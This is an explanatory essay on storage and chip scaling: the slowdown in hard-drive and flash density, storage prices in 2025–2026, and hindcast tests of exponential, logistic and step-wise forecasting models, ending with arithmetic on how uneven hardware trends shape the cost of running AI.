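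Hard drives still hold about 80% of the data in the cloud, according to 虎嗅网's *被看衰的HDD，凭什么成了AI 的“数据终点站”？* (2026). But as their capacity grows, they can make fewer seeks per terabyte. A drive that makes 100 seeks a second offers 25 per terabyte if it holds 4 terabytes, but only 2.5 if it holds 40. *Could cloud storage be disrupted in the next decade?* (Chatzieleftheriou, Stefanovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how cloud companies cope by using part of each drive for active data and filling the rest with data that customers rarely need.

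### From thin-film heads to heated disks

A hard drive stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains on a spinning disk. A head flying a few nanometres above the surface magnetises the patch in one of two directions and later detects the direction. Areal density rises when the patches shrink.

Early heads were machined from magnetic ceramic. Thin-film heads, which IBM introduced in 1979, are deposited in layers like a chip, so they can be smaller and write narrower tracks. They still read by induction, in which passing bits create a voltage in a coil. Smaller bits create a weaker voltage, so magnetoresistive heads, introduced in 1991, read with a separate sensor whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. Giant magnetoresistive heads, introduced in 1997, use stacks of very thin layers that respond much more strongly.

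*Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems* (Grochowski and Halem, 2003) shows that storage density grew faster with each new type of sensor. The table adds later estimates to their data.

| Period | Main technology | Yearly growth in areal density | Yearly fall in price per terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1991 | inductive heads, later thin-film | 25% | – |
| 1991–1997 | magnetoresistive heads | 60% | 37% |
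| 1997–2002 | giant magnetoresistive heads | 100% | 50% |
| about 2005–2010 | perpendicular recording | 30–40% | – |
| 2009–2018 | perpendicular recording | 14% (to about 2016) | 24% |
| 2018–2024 | perpendicular recording | – | 6% |

Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn give the 14% figure in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* and also found that growth was still slowing. The last two price figures are rougher because they combine a typical 2009 price of $200 per terabyte, from the news report *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), with one regular buyer's receipts in Kretzschmar's *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad* (2026). The buyer paid $18 per terabyte in 2018 and $12.50 in 2024, usually in Black Friday sales.

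The blog post *BIts per square inch vs. Dollars per GB* (2012) distinguishes price from density. If a drive's price stays the same, density growth of 60% cuts the price per terabyte by 37%, while growth of 14% would cut it by only 12%. The price per terabyte fell by more than that after 2009, partly because each drive held more disks.

### Small grains, stable grains, writable grains

Better sensors could not solve the next problem, which lay in the disk itself. Each bit needs many grains, because with only a few its edges are ragged and the signal is noisy. Smaller bits therefore need smaller grains. But heat can flip a grain at random, and the average time before it does so is roughly

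time to flip ≈ 1 nanosecond × e^(KV / k_B·T)

where V is the grain's volume, K is the energy per unit volume that holds its magnetisation in place, and k_B·T is the thermal energy at temperature T. If the exponent is 60, a grain lasts about 3.6 billion years. Halving the grain's volume halves the exponent to 30, and the grain lasts three hours.

Engineers can restore the exponent by choosing a material with twice the K. But the field needed to write on the material rises roughly in proportion to K, and the magnetic materials available for heads limit the field they can produce. A material magnetically hard enough to keep small grains stable may therefore be impossible to write on.

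This conflict ended longitudinal recording, in which the bits lie flat along the track. Perpendicular recording, on sale from 2005, stands the bits upright above a soft magnetic layer that strengthens the head's field. The stronger field permits magnetically harder materials and smaller grains. IEEE SCV MagSoc's *Future Technology Options & Limits for Hard Disk Drives* (2010) put the limit at about 150 gigabits per square inch for longitudinal recording and about 1,000 for perpendicular. According to IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording*, perpendicular drives had reached about 300 at the time and would soon reach their limit if density grew 30–40% a year.

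Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) was the planned successor to perpendicular recording. A laser briefly heats a spot on the disk, which makes a very hard material easy to write on, and the bit becomes stable again as it cools. In 2005, Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* described HAMR as a Seagate research project, and *Hard Drive Directions* (Anderson, 2009) listed it among the innovations the industry would need once perpendicular recording reached its limits. But Seagate did not launch its main HAMR product line until 2024.

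In the meantime, manufacturers added disks, up to about nine per drive. They also filled drives with helium, which allows thinner disks. Overlapping the tracks like roof shingles added about 20% to capacity but ruled out rewriting small pieces of data. Each of these methods can be used only once or a few times, and extra disks also cost money.

The earlier model of a chain can be used to estimate the effect of the delay. Its average growth rate is (ln q)/T, where q is the factor by which a technology raises the ceiling and T is the number of years until the next technology. Perpendicular recording raised the ceiling by a factor of 6.7, and the next technology came 19 years later, which gives growth of about 11% a year. If it had come after eight years, growth would have been about 27% a year.

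HAMR has not yet brought back fast growth. It accounts for 40% of the capacity Seagate ships in nearline drives, the large models made for data centres, according to 华商网's *希捷HAMR产能已卖到2028年* (2026). Seagate's 40-terabyte generation should make up half of its HAMR shipments by the end of 2026, and a 50-terabyte generation is due in 2028, a gain of about 12% a year. Growth may still pick up if HAMR is in the slow early part of its own S-curve, but Seagate's published plans don't show this.

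### Kryder's law

Kryder's law takes its name from the headline of the Scientific American article, a profile of Mark Kryder, then Seagate's chief technology officer. The article reports that capacity had grown 1,000-fold within a decade and a half, or about 58% a year, but states no formula. A faster version later spread. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008) gives it as a 1,000-fold increase every 10.5 years, or a doubling about every 13 months, and reports that analysts already considered this impossible with existing technology. At that rate, density would have risen a millionfold over the 21 years from 2005 to 2026, but it rose roughly 20-fold.

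Extrapolating from the years of fastest growth led to the same kind of error. *Where's My Petabyte Disk Drive?* shows that actual density in 2016 was a thousandth of what it would have been if the 1997–2002 trend had continued. By then, growth had returned to its pace of the 1970s and 1980s.

Kryder's later forecast was more cautious. Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives—What Comes Next?*, assumed growth of 40% a year, which would have given a 2.5-inch drive with two disks about 40 terabytes by 2020, at a cost of about $40. In 2014 such drives held around 500 gigabytes per disk. The Register (2014) judged that they wouldn't reach the required 20 terabytes per disk by 2020, since that would have taken growth of 85% a year. In 2020 a two-disk drive of this size held 2 terabytes, a twentieth of the forecast. Kretzschmar paid $14.58 per terabyte that October for a larger type of drive,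 almost 15 times the forecast price of $1.

Kryder and Kim did better on the question they set out to answer, which was whether another technology would replace hard drives. They compared 13 candidates and correctly concluded that hard drives would probably still be the cheapest per terabyte in 2020. Hard drives improved slowly, but they remained cheaper because the alternatives had problems of their own.

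### Who sees the ceiling

Forecasters have also been too pessimistic. In the late 1990s, Stanley Charap and colleagues used a well-known model to estimate the limit of longitudinal recording at about 40 gigabits per square inch. By 2005, Seagate was shipping drives with 110 gigabits per square inch, and Anderson's chart marks Charap's limit as broken. Grochowski and Halem wrote in 2003 that every past limit projected for magnetic recording had proved wrong, though they expected growth to slow from 100% a year.

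In a 1992 study of disk-drive components, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*, the business scholar Clayton Christensen compared such limits across firms. Across the industry, the performance of each type of component followed an S-curve. But the curves flattened at different levels in different firms, and some firms got far more performance from the conventional technology than others that had already abandoned it. Christensen argued that a plateau may result from managers' forecasts, because managers who expect a technology to mature move their engineers to its successor, and the older technology then stops improving at their firm.

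Firms that switched to new components early gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old ones. New entrants were at a disadvantage in developing new components. This contradicts Foster's advice to move money to the rival technology as the old curve flattens, at least for parts inside an otherwise unchanged product.

Christensen's finding applies best to limits set by engineering skill, such as how finely a firm can make a head. Thermal decay affects every manufacturer alike, and progress in perpendicular recording slowed across the industry near its predicted ceiling. Even so, one company's flattening curve is weak evidence that the technology has reached its limit.

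### Flash memory's three routes

An SSD stores data in flash memory, usually NAND. Each flash cell is a transistor that traps electrons, and the trapped charge changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on. Manufacturers have found three ways to put more bits on a chip.

Flash manufacturers first increased capacity by shrinking the cell. Halving its width and length fits four times as many cells into the same area. Grochowski (2012) records flash going from 16-megabit chips with 600-nanometre features to 128-gigabit chips with 19-nanometre features, an 8,000-fold increase in capacity per chip. Shrinking accounts for a factor of about 1,000, and larger chips and more bits per cell account for the rest. Below 20 nanometres, a cell holds so few electrons that losing a few can change its value, and neighbouring cells disturb each other. Grochowski's roadmap included a 12-nanometre chip,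 but manufacturers stopped at around 15 nanometres.

Manufacturers can also increase the capacity of flash memory by distinguishing more levels of charge in each cell. Storing b bits in a cell takes 2^b levels, so each extra bit doubles the number of levels, but it increases capacity by a smaller percentage than the one before.

| Bits per cell | Charge levels | Capacity gained from the last bit |
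|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 33% |
| 5 | 32 | 25% |
| 6 | 64 | 20% |

Closely spaced levels also make the cells wear out sooner. Manufacturers compensate with spare capacity, but Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues note that at some point the spare capacity needed exceeds the capacity gained. Four bits per cell are now common, so adding more bits can increase capacity only a little further.

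Since 2013, most of the growth has come from stacking cells in layers. Samsung's first such chip had 24 layers and held 128 gigabits, no more than the best flat chip. Layer counts reached 128 around 2020, and SK Hynix began mass production of a 321-layer chip in late 2024. From 2013 to 2024, layer counts grew by about 27% a year.

Capacity rises only in proportion to the number of layers, and depositing each layer adds to the cost. If the other steps in making a wafer cost as much as 100 layers, going from 100 to 200 layers cuts the cost per bit by 25%, and going from 200 to 400 cuts it by 17%. The cost per bit can never fall below the cost of one layer divided by the number of bits it holds. Manufacturers also have to etch narrow holes through the whole stack, and deeper holes have more defects. Building several shorter stacks on top of one another avoids the deepest holes but repeats the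 expensive steps.

Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was hard to see how flash density could keep growing exponentially for another decade. Layer counts have since risen 2.5-fold. The 2009 news report on Kryder and Kim's study likewise predicted that flash would stop scaling before 2020, which was correct for flat cells but not for flash as a whole.

By the mid-2010s, flash stored more bits per square inch than hard drives, as CIO's *Flash memory's density surpasses hard drives for first time* reports. Flash remained more expensive per gigabyte because an area of processed silicon costs far more than the same area of coated disk. It cost nearly ten times as much per gigabyte as hard drives in 2009 and, at the retail prices below, about eight times as much in 2024 and ten times as much in 2026.

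### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Both kinds of storage became much more expensive, though by different amounts for different buyers.

| Product | Earlier price per terabyte | Later price per terabyte | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-terabyte external hard drive | $12.50 (November 2024) | $27.50 (November 2026) | 2.2× |
| 4-terabyte Samsung SSD | $98 (2024) | $275 (September 2026) | 2.8× |
| Average of all Seagate drives | $15.00 (mid-2025) | $16.50 (mid-2026) | 1.1× |

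The hard-drive prices in the first row come from Kretzschmar, and the SSD prices from Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*. The last row divides Seagate's revenue by the capacity it shipped, using figures from Mellor (2026), *Seagate HAMRing customers*. Large cloud companies buy most of that capacity, often under long-term contracts, which probably explains why the average rose so little. Businesses without such contracts pay far more. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* puts a 30-terabyte SSD at $22,600, or about $750 per terabyte.

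Flash prices rose for the same reasons as other memory prices. According to TechNews 科技新報's *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026), contract prices for hard drives had risen for five quarters in a row by June 2026 because manufacturers supplied data centres first and ran short of ordinary drives. Because flash is expensive, cloud companies also have little reason to replace hard drives with it.

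In November 2026 the contract price of a common flash chip, used in memory cards and USB drives, fell by 8% to $28.20, its first drop in 23 months, according to 东方财富网's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026). This is only one chip, and TrendForce still expected flash contract prices as a whole to rise by 8–13% in the fourth quarter. It expects them to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, with declines across all products from the second quarter, according to 권's *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (2026).

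The turn came from both demand and supply. Chinese cloud companies cut their SSD orders by more than American companies increased theirs, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026). Flash makers plan to invest 26.7% more in 2027 and produce 25–30% more bits, partly through taller stacks and more four-bit cells, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. Long-term contracts could slow the fall in prices. SanDisk has committed half of its 2027 output and two-thirds of its 2028 output to such contracts, according to Burke and colleagues.

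### Rising prices and falling costs

Seagate's accounts make it possible to separate the market from the technology. Its gross margin rose from 37.4% to 52.3% in the year to mid-2026. Subtracting the margin from the average price leaves a production cost of $9.40 per terabyte in 2025 and $7.90 in 2026, so the cost fell by 16% while the price rose by 10%. At the old margin, a terabyte would have sold for about $12.60. (Part of the fall in cost reflects a shift towards large drives, which are cheaper per terabyte.)

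The market doesn't explain the long slowdown in the same way. Hard-drive density was already growing slowly before floods in Thailand disrupted production in 2011, and well before AI companies began buying storage on this scale. From 2018 to 2024, prices fell by only 6% a year, without a shortage comparable to today's. Density gains from perpendicular recording had levelled off, and its successor was late. In flash, cells can no longer be made smaller, and the number of bits per cell is close to its limit. Manufacturers are still stacking more layers, but the savings are shrinking.

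Slow technical progress has also made the hard-drive shortage worse. 虎嗅网 reports that demand for nearline capacity is growing by 40–50% a year and supply by 30–35%, and that neither Seagate nor Western Digital plans to build more drives. Without building more drives, they can expand supply only by putting more capacity into each one and making a larger share of them nearline models. If density had grown by 40% a year, as Kryder and Kim assumed, most of the gap would have closed without a new factory.

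Flash makers are already adding output, but most of Seagate's supply is sold through 2028, according to Shilov (2026) in *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027*. If the 20-terabyte drive's price had kept falling by 6% a year after 2024, it would now be about $11 per terabyte. A return to that trend would cut the drive's current price by 60%.

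## How exponential, S-curve and step models perform on past data

Kryder and Kim knew the history of disk density well, but their forecast for 2020 was about 20 times too high. A curve can fit past data closely and then miss the next ten years, so researchers test growth models in two ways. They measure how well a model fits the complete record, or they run a hindcast, fitting the model to earlier years and scoring its predictions for the most recent ones. S-curves have done very well on tests of fit, but in the best-known hindcast that included them, their predictions were less accurate than a forecast of no change.

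### Six waves of transistor density

Burg and Ausubel took the densest chip of each year from Fairchild and Intel between 1959 and 2013 and fitted three models to transistor density, measured in transistors per square millimetre. They used density instead of the usual count per chip because chip area was also growing, doubling every 8.3 years. The number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later. Density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that.

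The first model is a stepwise exponential with those two density rates. The second is a sum of two logistic curves with midpoints in 1979 and 2008, each taking 9.5 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The third is a sum of six logistic curves with midpoints in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008.

| Model | Parameters | Root-mean-square error | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise exponential | 4 or 5 | 0.071 | −26 |
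| Two waves | 6 | 0.034 | −40 |
| Six waves | 18 | 0.008 | −46 |

The last column is the corrected Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters:

AICc = −2 ln L + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. Lower scores are better. If two models' scores differ by Δ, the data support the lower-scoring model e^(Δ/2) times as strongly as the other. By this measure, the data support the two-wave model about 1,100 times as strongly as the stepwise exponential, and the six-wave model 20 times as strongly as the two-wave model.

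In each wave of the six-wave model, density rises at least tenfold within about six years and then hardly grows for at least three. Burg and Ausubel conclude that miniaturisation was rapid for only two-thirds of the transistor's history, and that their results cast doubt on an exponential process. They tentatively link the waves to inventions such as the planar transistor of 1959, silicon gates around 1970 and deep-ultraviolet lithography in the 1990s. The matching is loose, and one item on their list, for example, is Intel's 80486 processor, which is a product rather than a technique.

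### How much the good fit proves

Some of the improvement in fit was inevitable, because a two-wave curve is a six-wave curve with four of the waves set to zero. The best six-wave curve therefore cannot have a larger error than the best two-wave curve. Similarly, an exponential is the limit of a logistic curve as its ceiling goes to infinity. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) fitted several models to historical statistics on AI and found that a sum of logistic curves fitted best, followed by a single logistic curve and then an exponential. It presents this as a strong refutation of the view that AI will keep growing exponentially, but a careful fit to any data would put those three models in that order or tie them.

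In 1998, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam generated artificial data from known growth processes and found that measures of fit alone were not enough to identify the process behind the data. *Sigmoids behaving badly* quotes their warning about this.

AICc is meant to correct for this. With one chip a year, n is at most 55, and the penalty terms come to 14 for six parameters and 55 for 18. The six-wave model still had the better score, but the penalty covers only its 18 fitted parameters, not the search that settled on six waves. Burg and Ausubel's program looked for steep rises followed by several nearly flat years, and favored steady stretches. Such a program will probably find these patterns in any noisy record. Burg and Ausubel argue that reading the timing of the waves directly from the data limits overfitting, but timings read this way also reflect noise in the data.

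Using only Intel's top chip from each year adds flat stretches to the data, because Intel's best density jumps when the company moves to a new manufacturing process and then stays roughly constant until the next one. The average price-performance of AI chips similarly stayed flat until buyers switched to Blackwell. Burg and Ausubel had good reasons for using one top chip per year, since only top-end models have data from the early years and including older designs would hide the state of the art. Still, a record that combined several manufacturers on different schedules would probably look smoother.

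Burg and Ausubel's strongest statistical objection to the exponential is that its errors are autocorrelated, meaning that a year above the curve tends to follow another. Every point since 1999 lies above the curve. This is evidence against a fixed exponential with independent errors each year, but not against exponential growth in which a good or bad year permanently shifts the level, because that process also stays on one side of a fitted curve for years at a time. The usual form of AICc also assumes independent errors, so it favors curves with many bends too strongly when the data are autocorrelated.

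It also matters whether the logistic curves describe density or its logarithm. Burg and Ausubel define the waves in terms of density, but they took logarithms of the data before fitting and list the ceilings as powers of ten. The two readings give very different histories. If the second of the two waves is a logistic curve in density with a ceiling of 10 million transistors per square millimetre, density at its midpoint in 2008 was about 5 million. If it is a logistic curve in the logarithm, climbing from about 10^3.5 to 10^7, density in 2008 was only about 180,000. The fifth of the six waves had already levelled off at about 680,000 by then, so the first reading must be the right one. (Two of the published ceilings lie outside their own confidence intervals and are presumably misprints.)

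Taking logarithms was sensible because it gives a 10% error the same weight in every year. On the original scale, a 10% error in 2013 is about 900,000 transistors per square millimetre, more than the first five waves combined, so data from before 2000 would have had almost no effect on the fit.

None of the three models was tested as a forecast, but the years since 2013 allow a rough check. Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip sizes in 2014, so the comparison has to use another company's chip. NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or 98 million per square millimetre. The two-wave model levels off at 10 million per square millimetre and the six-wave model at about 9 million. The stepwise exponential had the worst fit of the three but comes closest, since doubling every 33 months from 9 million in 2013 gives 87 million in 2022.

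That is only one chip, and it is a GPU from a different factory. In 2021, Burg and Ausubel wrote that the next wave after the sixth was due, and they speculated that density would level off after one or two more. An elevenfold rise over nine years is about what one more wave would produce. The later data rule out an end to growth in 2013, but they fit a seventh wave as well as they fit an exponential.

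### Twenty-five technologies and five hidden years

Sood and colleagues ran a hindcast on 804 yearly records for 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best product on sale each year, measured by the quality that mattered most to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps and bytes per square inch for memory. They held out the last five years of data, fitted each model to the rest and compared its predictions with what happened.

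Their own model, Step And Wait, contains no smooth growth. Performance stays constant for a random number of years, jumps by a random amount and then stays constant again. To predict the next jump, the model combines the technology's own history with that of the others. Leaving out the explanatory variables, the prediction works out as

predicted step = w × (the technology's own average step) + (1 − w) × (the typical step across all technologies)

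with w = Mn/(Mn + a − 1), where n is the number of steps so far and M and a are constants estimated from all the data. A technology with no history gets the typical step. As its record grows, w approaches 1 and its own average takes over. The model predicts waiting times in the same way, and repeating the two calculations gives a staircase that runs as far into the future as needed.

| Model | Median error (log scale) | The same error as a factor | Median error with explanatory variables |
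|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | 1.57 | 0.30 |
| Gompertz (an asymmetric S-curve) | 0.31 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| No change | 0.24 | 1.27 | – |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.13 |

Sood and colleagues shifted each smooth curve to pass through the last known data point, which generally improved its predictions. A wrong starting level therefore does not explain why the smooth curves performed worse.

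The explanatory variables in the last column include the year a technology came on the market and the number of rivals it had. They improve the exponential and make the logistic curve slightly worse, so the two perform about equally well. The logistic curve's large advantage over the exponential in the first column is therefore not very robust. Step And Wait has by far the lowest median in the last column, but its error was smaller than the exponential's for only 13 of the 25 technologies. It was larger for the other 12, including fibre optics, laser printers and semiconductor storage.

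### Why "no change" did so well

Many of these technologies rarely improve. Incandescent lamps went almost 20 years between improvements on average, and optical discs almost 11. For 12 of the 25 technologies, the average gap is at least five years, the length of the whole test. Five of Step And Wait's errors are 0.00, and the simplest explanation is that those technologies did not improve in the hidden years.

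An invented example shows how the length of the test matters. Suppose a technology jumps by a factor of 3.3 (1.2 on a natural-log scale) every 12 years, so that it improves by 0.1 a year on average. If a five-year test starts at a random time, the chance that it includes no jump is seven in 12. In that case a forecast of no change is exactly right, while an exponential with the correct long-run growth rate is wrong every year, by 0.3 on average. When there is a jump, the forecast of no change can be badly wrong, but this happens in fewer than half of the cases, so a median over many technologies hides it.

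If only the length of the test changes, to 24 years, the same technology always jumps twice. The "no change" forecast then has an average error of 1.25 in natural log units, a factor of 3.5, while the exponential forecast is off by about 0.4, a factor of 1.5.

AI chips improve so fast that a forecast of "no change" can be far off even over five years. It would be wrong by a factor of 2.8 on average over that period if 16-bit price-performance keeps growing by 41% a year. Sood and colleagues did include magnetic storage, one of the technologies covered earlier. Its performance doubled every 28 months in their data, far more slowly than Kryder's law predicts.

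### Exponential growth as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong an exponential forecast is likely to be. They started with yearly costs for 66 technologies, among them transistors, chemicals, solar panels and beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. Their model treats the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

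y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. In an ordinary exponential fit, costs are expected to return to the trend line after a bad year, whereas in a random walk the next year starts from the new level.

The forecast simply extends the average change of the last m years. Two things can go wrong with it. Over a horizon of τ years, τ new shocks accumulate, which adds τK² to the variance of the error. The estimate of μ is also uncertain, with variance K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies it by τ. Together,

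variance of the error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The two parts of the error variance are equal when τ = m, which means the forecast reaches as far into the future as the data reach into the past. For longer forecasts, uncertainty about the trend accounts for more than half of the variance.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate in the formula, but they were larger because years of fast improvement tend to follow one another. Allowing for that correlation roughly doubles the variance at long horizons and makes the formula fit the data. Longer histories gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years of changes in their main comparison. This is some evidence that exponential rates are stable, since older data would have made the forecasts worse if the rates had been shifting a lot.

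Transistors can serve as a worked case. Their cost fell by 0.50 a year on a natural-log scale over 38 years of data, with K = 0.24. Using Farmer and Lafond's full formula, including the correlation, the forecasts are:

| Years ahead | Central forecast: cost falls by a factor of | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.7 |
| 5 | 12 | 2.8 to 53 |
| 10 | 148 | 16 to 1,400 |
| 20 | 22,000 | 630 to 770,000 |

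The top of the ten-year range is 90 times the bottom. The range for memory chips is wider, from 2.5 to about 3,200, because DRAM prices are more volatile. Across the whole sample, technologies that improved faster tended to be more volatile, but Farmer and Lafond could not establish why.

These ranges are wide, but they don't allow for a ceiling on progress, which is the possibility that matters most to the S-curve view. At 20 years, the bottom of the range is still a 630-fold fall in cost. A ceiling at ten times today's level would be far outside the range, but only because the model has no term for ceilings. The tested errors do include the effect of any slowdowns in the 53 histories. However, the sample leaves out the 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, and a forecaster at the start of each record could not have known which ones those would be. At horizons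 beyond 11 years, actual progress was also slightly slower than forecast, though Farmer and Lafond had much less data there.

Hard drives show how far off the method can be when a successor is late. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the natural log of hard drive cost fell by 0.58 a year, with K = 0.32. For the 15 years from 2009 to 2024, those figures give a central forecast of a 6,000-fold fall in price and a 95% range that begins at about 75-fold. At the prices given earlier, the actual fall was 16-fold, from $200 per terabyte to $12.50. A 95% range should miss one time in 20, and hard drives are a hand-picked case, so this doesn't refute the method. But forecasts need some allowance beyond the stated range for the possibility that a technology runs out of room to improve.

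### Time or production

The models so far treat progress as a function of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, from a study of aircraft, that cost depends on how much the industry has made. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

ln(cost) = constant + ω · ln(cumulative production)

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that transistor costs fell 44% with each doubling of cumulative production (an experience exponent of ω = −0.849).

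*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six forecasting laws in hindcasts of 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, although Farmer and Lafond describe the result as roughly a tie with an exponential decline in cost over time. Lafond and colleagues also found the two methods roughly tied on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better in their test, even though its forecasts used actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know.

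The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially as well. If cumulative production grows at a rate r, Wright's law gives costs that change by ω·r every year, which is an exponential in time. The estimates for computer hardware agree closely:

| Technology | Growth of cumulative production, r | ω | ω·r | Measured yearly change in log cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.582 | −0.849 | −0.494 | −0.498 |
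| DRAM | 0.634 | −0.680 | −0.431 | −0.446 |
| Hard disks | 0.608 | −0.911 | −0.554 | −0.593 |

Irregular production would help to distinguish them, but adding up production over many years smooths out the irregularities. For DRAM, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.25 for production and only 0.13 for cumulative production.

Whether progress depends on time or on production matters when production growth changes. Suppose the growth rate of cumulative transistor production halved, from 0.58 to 0.29 a year. Costs would still fall by 39% a year if progress depends on time, but by only 22% if it depends on production. A government that subsidises an early technology to make it cheaper is relying on Wright's law. But as Lafond and colleagues stress, the correlation between production and cost doesn't establish that production is the cause. Falling prices also raise demand, and research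 spending tends to grow along with both. A steady exponential may therefore depend on steady growth in something else, as Moore's law depends on growing research effort.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Burg and Ausubel reject the exponential model, Sood and colleagues rank it last in the table above, and Farmer and Lafond find it a good basis for forecasts. These findings conflict mostly because each group measured something different.

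Farmer and Lafond's model gives a simple rule for when extrapolation beats "no change". Both forecasts suffer from the same future shocks. Beyond those, "no change" misses the drift, which adds μ²τ² to its squared error, while extrapolation gets the drift slightly wrong, which adds K²τ²/m. Extrapolation is therefore better, at any horizon, if

|μ| > K/√m

With five yearly changes to learn from, extrapolating the trend beats predicting no change only if the drift exceeds 0.45 times the volatility. The ratio is 2.1 for transistors, 1.8 for hard disks and 1.2 for DRAM, so extrapolation is clearly better. For aluminium made from ore it is 0.25, so predicting no change would be better with five years of data. Sood and colleagues' sample contains several similarly slow technologies, including three kinds of lamp that improved by 1% to 3% a year.

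Which model fits best also depends on the type of data. Sood and colleagues, like Burg and Ausubel, recorded the best product on sale, which improves in jumps when a firm launches something new. Farmer and Lafond used the average cost of a unit, which can change a little every year as factories improve. The same progress can easily appear as steps on the first measure and as a fairly smooth line on the second.

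The three groups also did not compare the same models. Burg and Ausubel did not test predictions on held-out years. Sood and colleagues compared forecasts from different models, but only up to five years ahead, about half the length of one of Burg and Ausubel's waves. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts up to 20 years ahead but did not include a logistic or step model.

A random walk without any waves is unlikely to explain Burg and Ausubel's pauses. If density grows at the later rate, doubling every 33 months, and is as volatile as transistor prices, only about one three-year stretch in 29 would show no growth. The 54-year record contains 18 such stretches, so chance alone should produce one pause at most. Unless the search exaggerated them, the pauses are probably real, though they may come from the timing of new products and manufacturing processes rather than from technologies reaching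 their limits.

### Forecasts over longer horizons

Direct comparisons of logistic and exponential forecasts over ten years or more are rare, and even half a century of chip data contains only a few separate 20-year periods. Solar and wind power offer some evidence, but those forecasts are of how much people install rather than how well the technology performs.

*Limits to growth* (2017) fitted a logistic curve to wind and solar capacity, including industry forecasts for the following four years. The curve levelled off at about 1.8 terawatts in 2030, in what the paper called an optimistic scenario. By the end of 2023 the world had installed about 2.4 terawatts. Farmer and Lafond instead overestimated growth. In 2015 they extended the exponential growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity,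 and electricity is only part of energy use. They presented their result as a simple extrapolation without error estimates, and noted that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential.

Neither shape describes the national data on wind and solar power well, according to *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026). After an erratic start, growth accelerates only briefly, until wind or solar reaches about 3% of a country's electricity. Growth then stays broadly steady for a long period, speeding up and slowing down in pulses but not levelling off early. Baumgartner, Way and colleagues, in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, blame unreliable energy technology forecasts on overfitting, biased selection of data and ad hoc assumptions. The same problems could affect curves fitted to chip data.

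Logistic forecasts tend to fail by placing the midpoint close to the present, according to *Sigmoids behaving badly*. In its fits to a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint moved forward with the forecast date until the real midpoint arrived. A forecast from July 2020 put the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic in late October of that year and total infections at 14 million. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many infections. Predictions of peak oil have also failed repeatedly since 1956, although oil is certainly finite, so knowing that a ceiling exists is evidently not enough to predict when growth will slow.

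The logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data on AI systems follows this pattern, with a midpoint only eight months before they published it. METR had considered S-curves a year earlier in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) but kept the two-parameter exponential. It had only 12 leading models to fit, and extra parameters seemed more likely to overfit than to improve the forecast.

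## What the separate trends mean for the cost of AI

The price of running an AI system covers arithmetic, data movement and storage, which have become cheaper at very different rates. Multiplying those rates together, or applying the fastest one to everything, makes future costs look far too low.

### Half arithmetic, half data movement

Take a job that costs $1 million today, half of it for arithmetic and half for moving data between the memory and the processor. Suppose a dollar buys 37% more arithmetic each year and 5.6% more memory bandwidth, close to the trends for NVIDIA's fastest GPUs. After t years the cost, in millions of dollars, is

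cost = 0.5 / 1.37^t + 0.5 / 1.056^t

| Year | Arithmetic per dollar | Bandwidth per dollar | Cost of the job | Share spent on data movement | Yearly gain in work per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | $1,000,000 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 4.8× | 1.3× | $484,000 | 79% | 12% |
| 10 | 23× | 1.7× | $311,000 | 93% | 8% |
| 20 | 540× | 3.0× | $169,000 | 99% | 6% |

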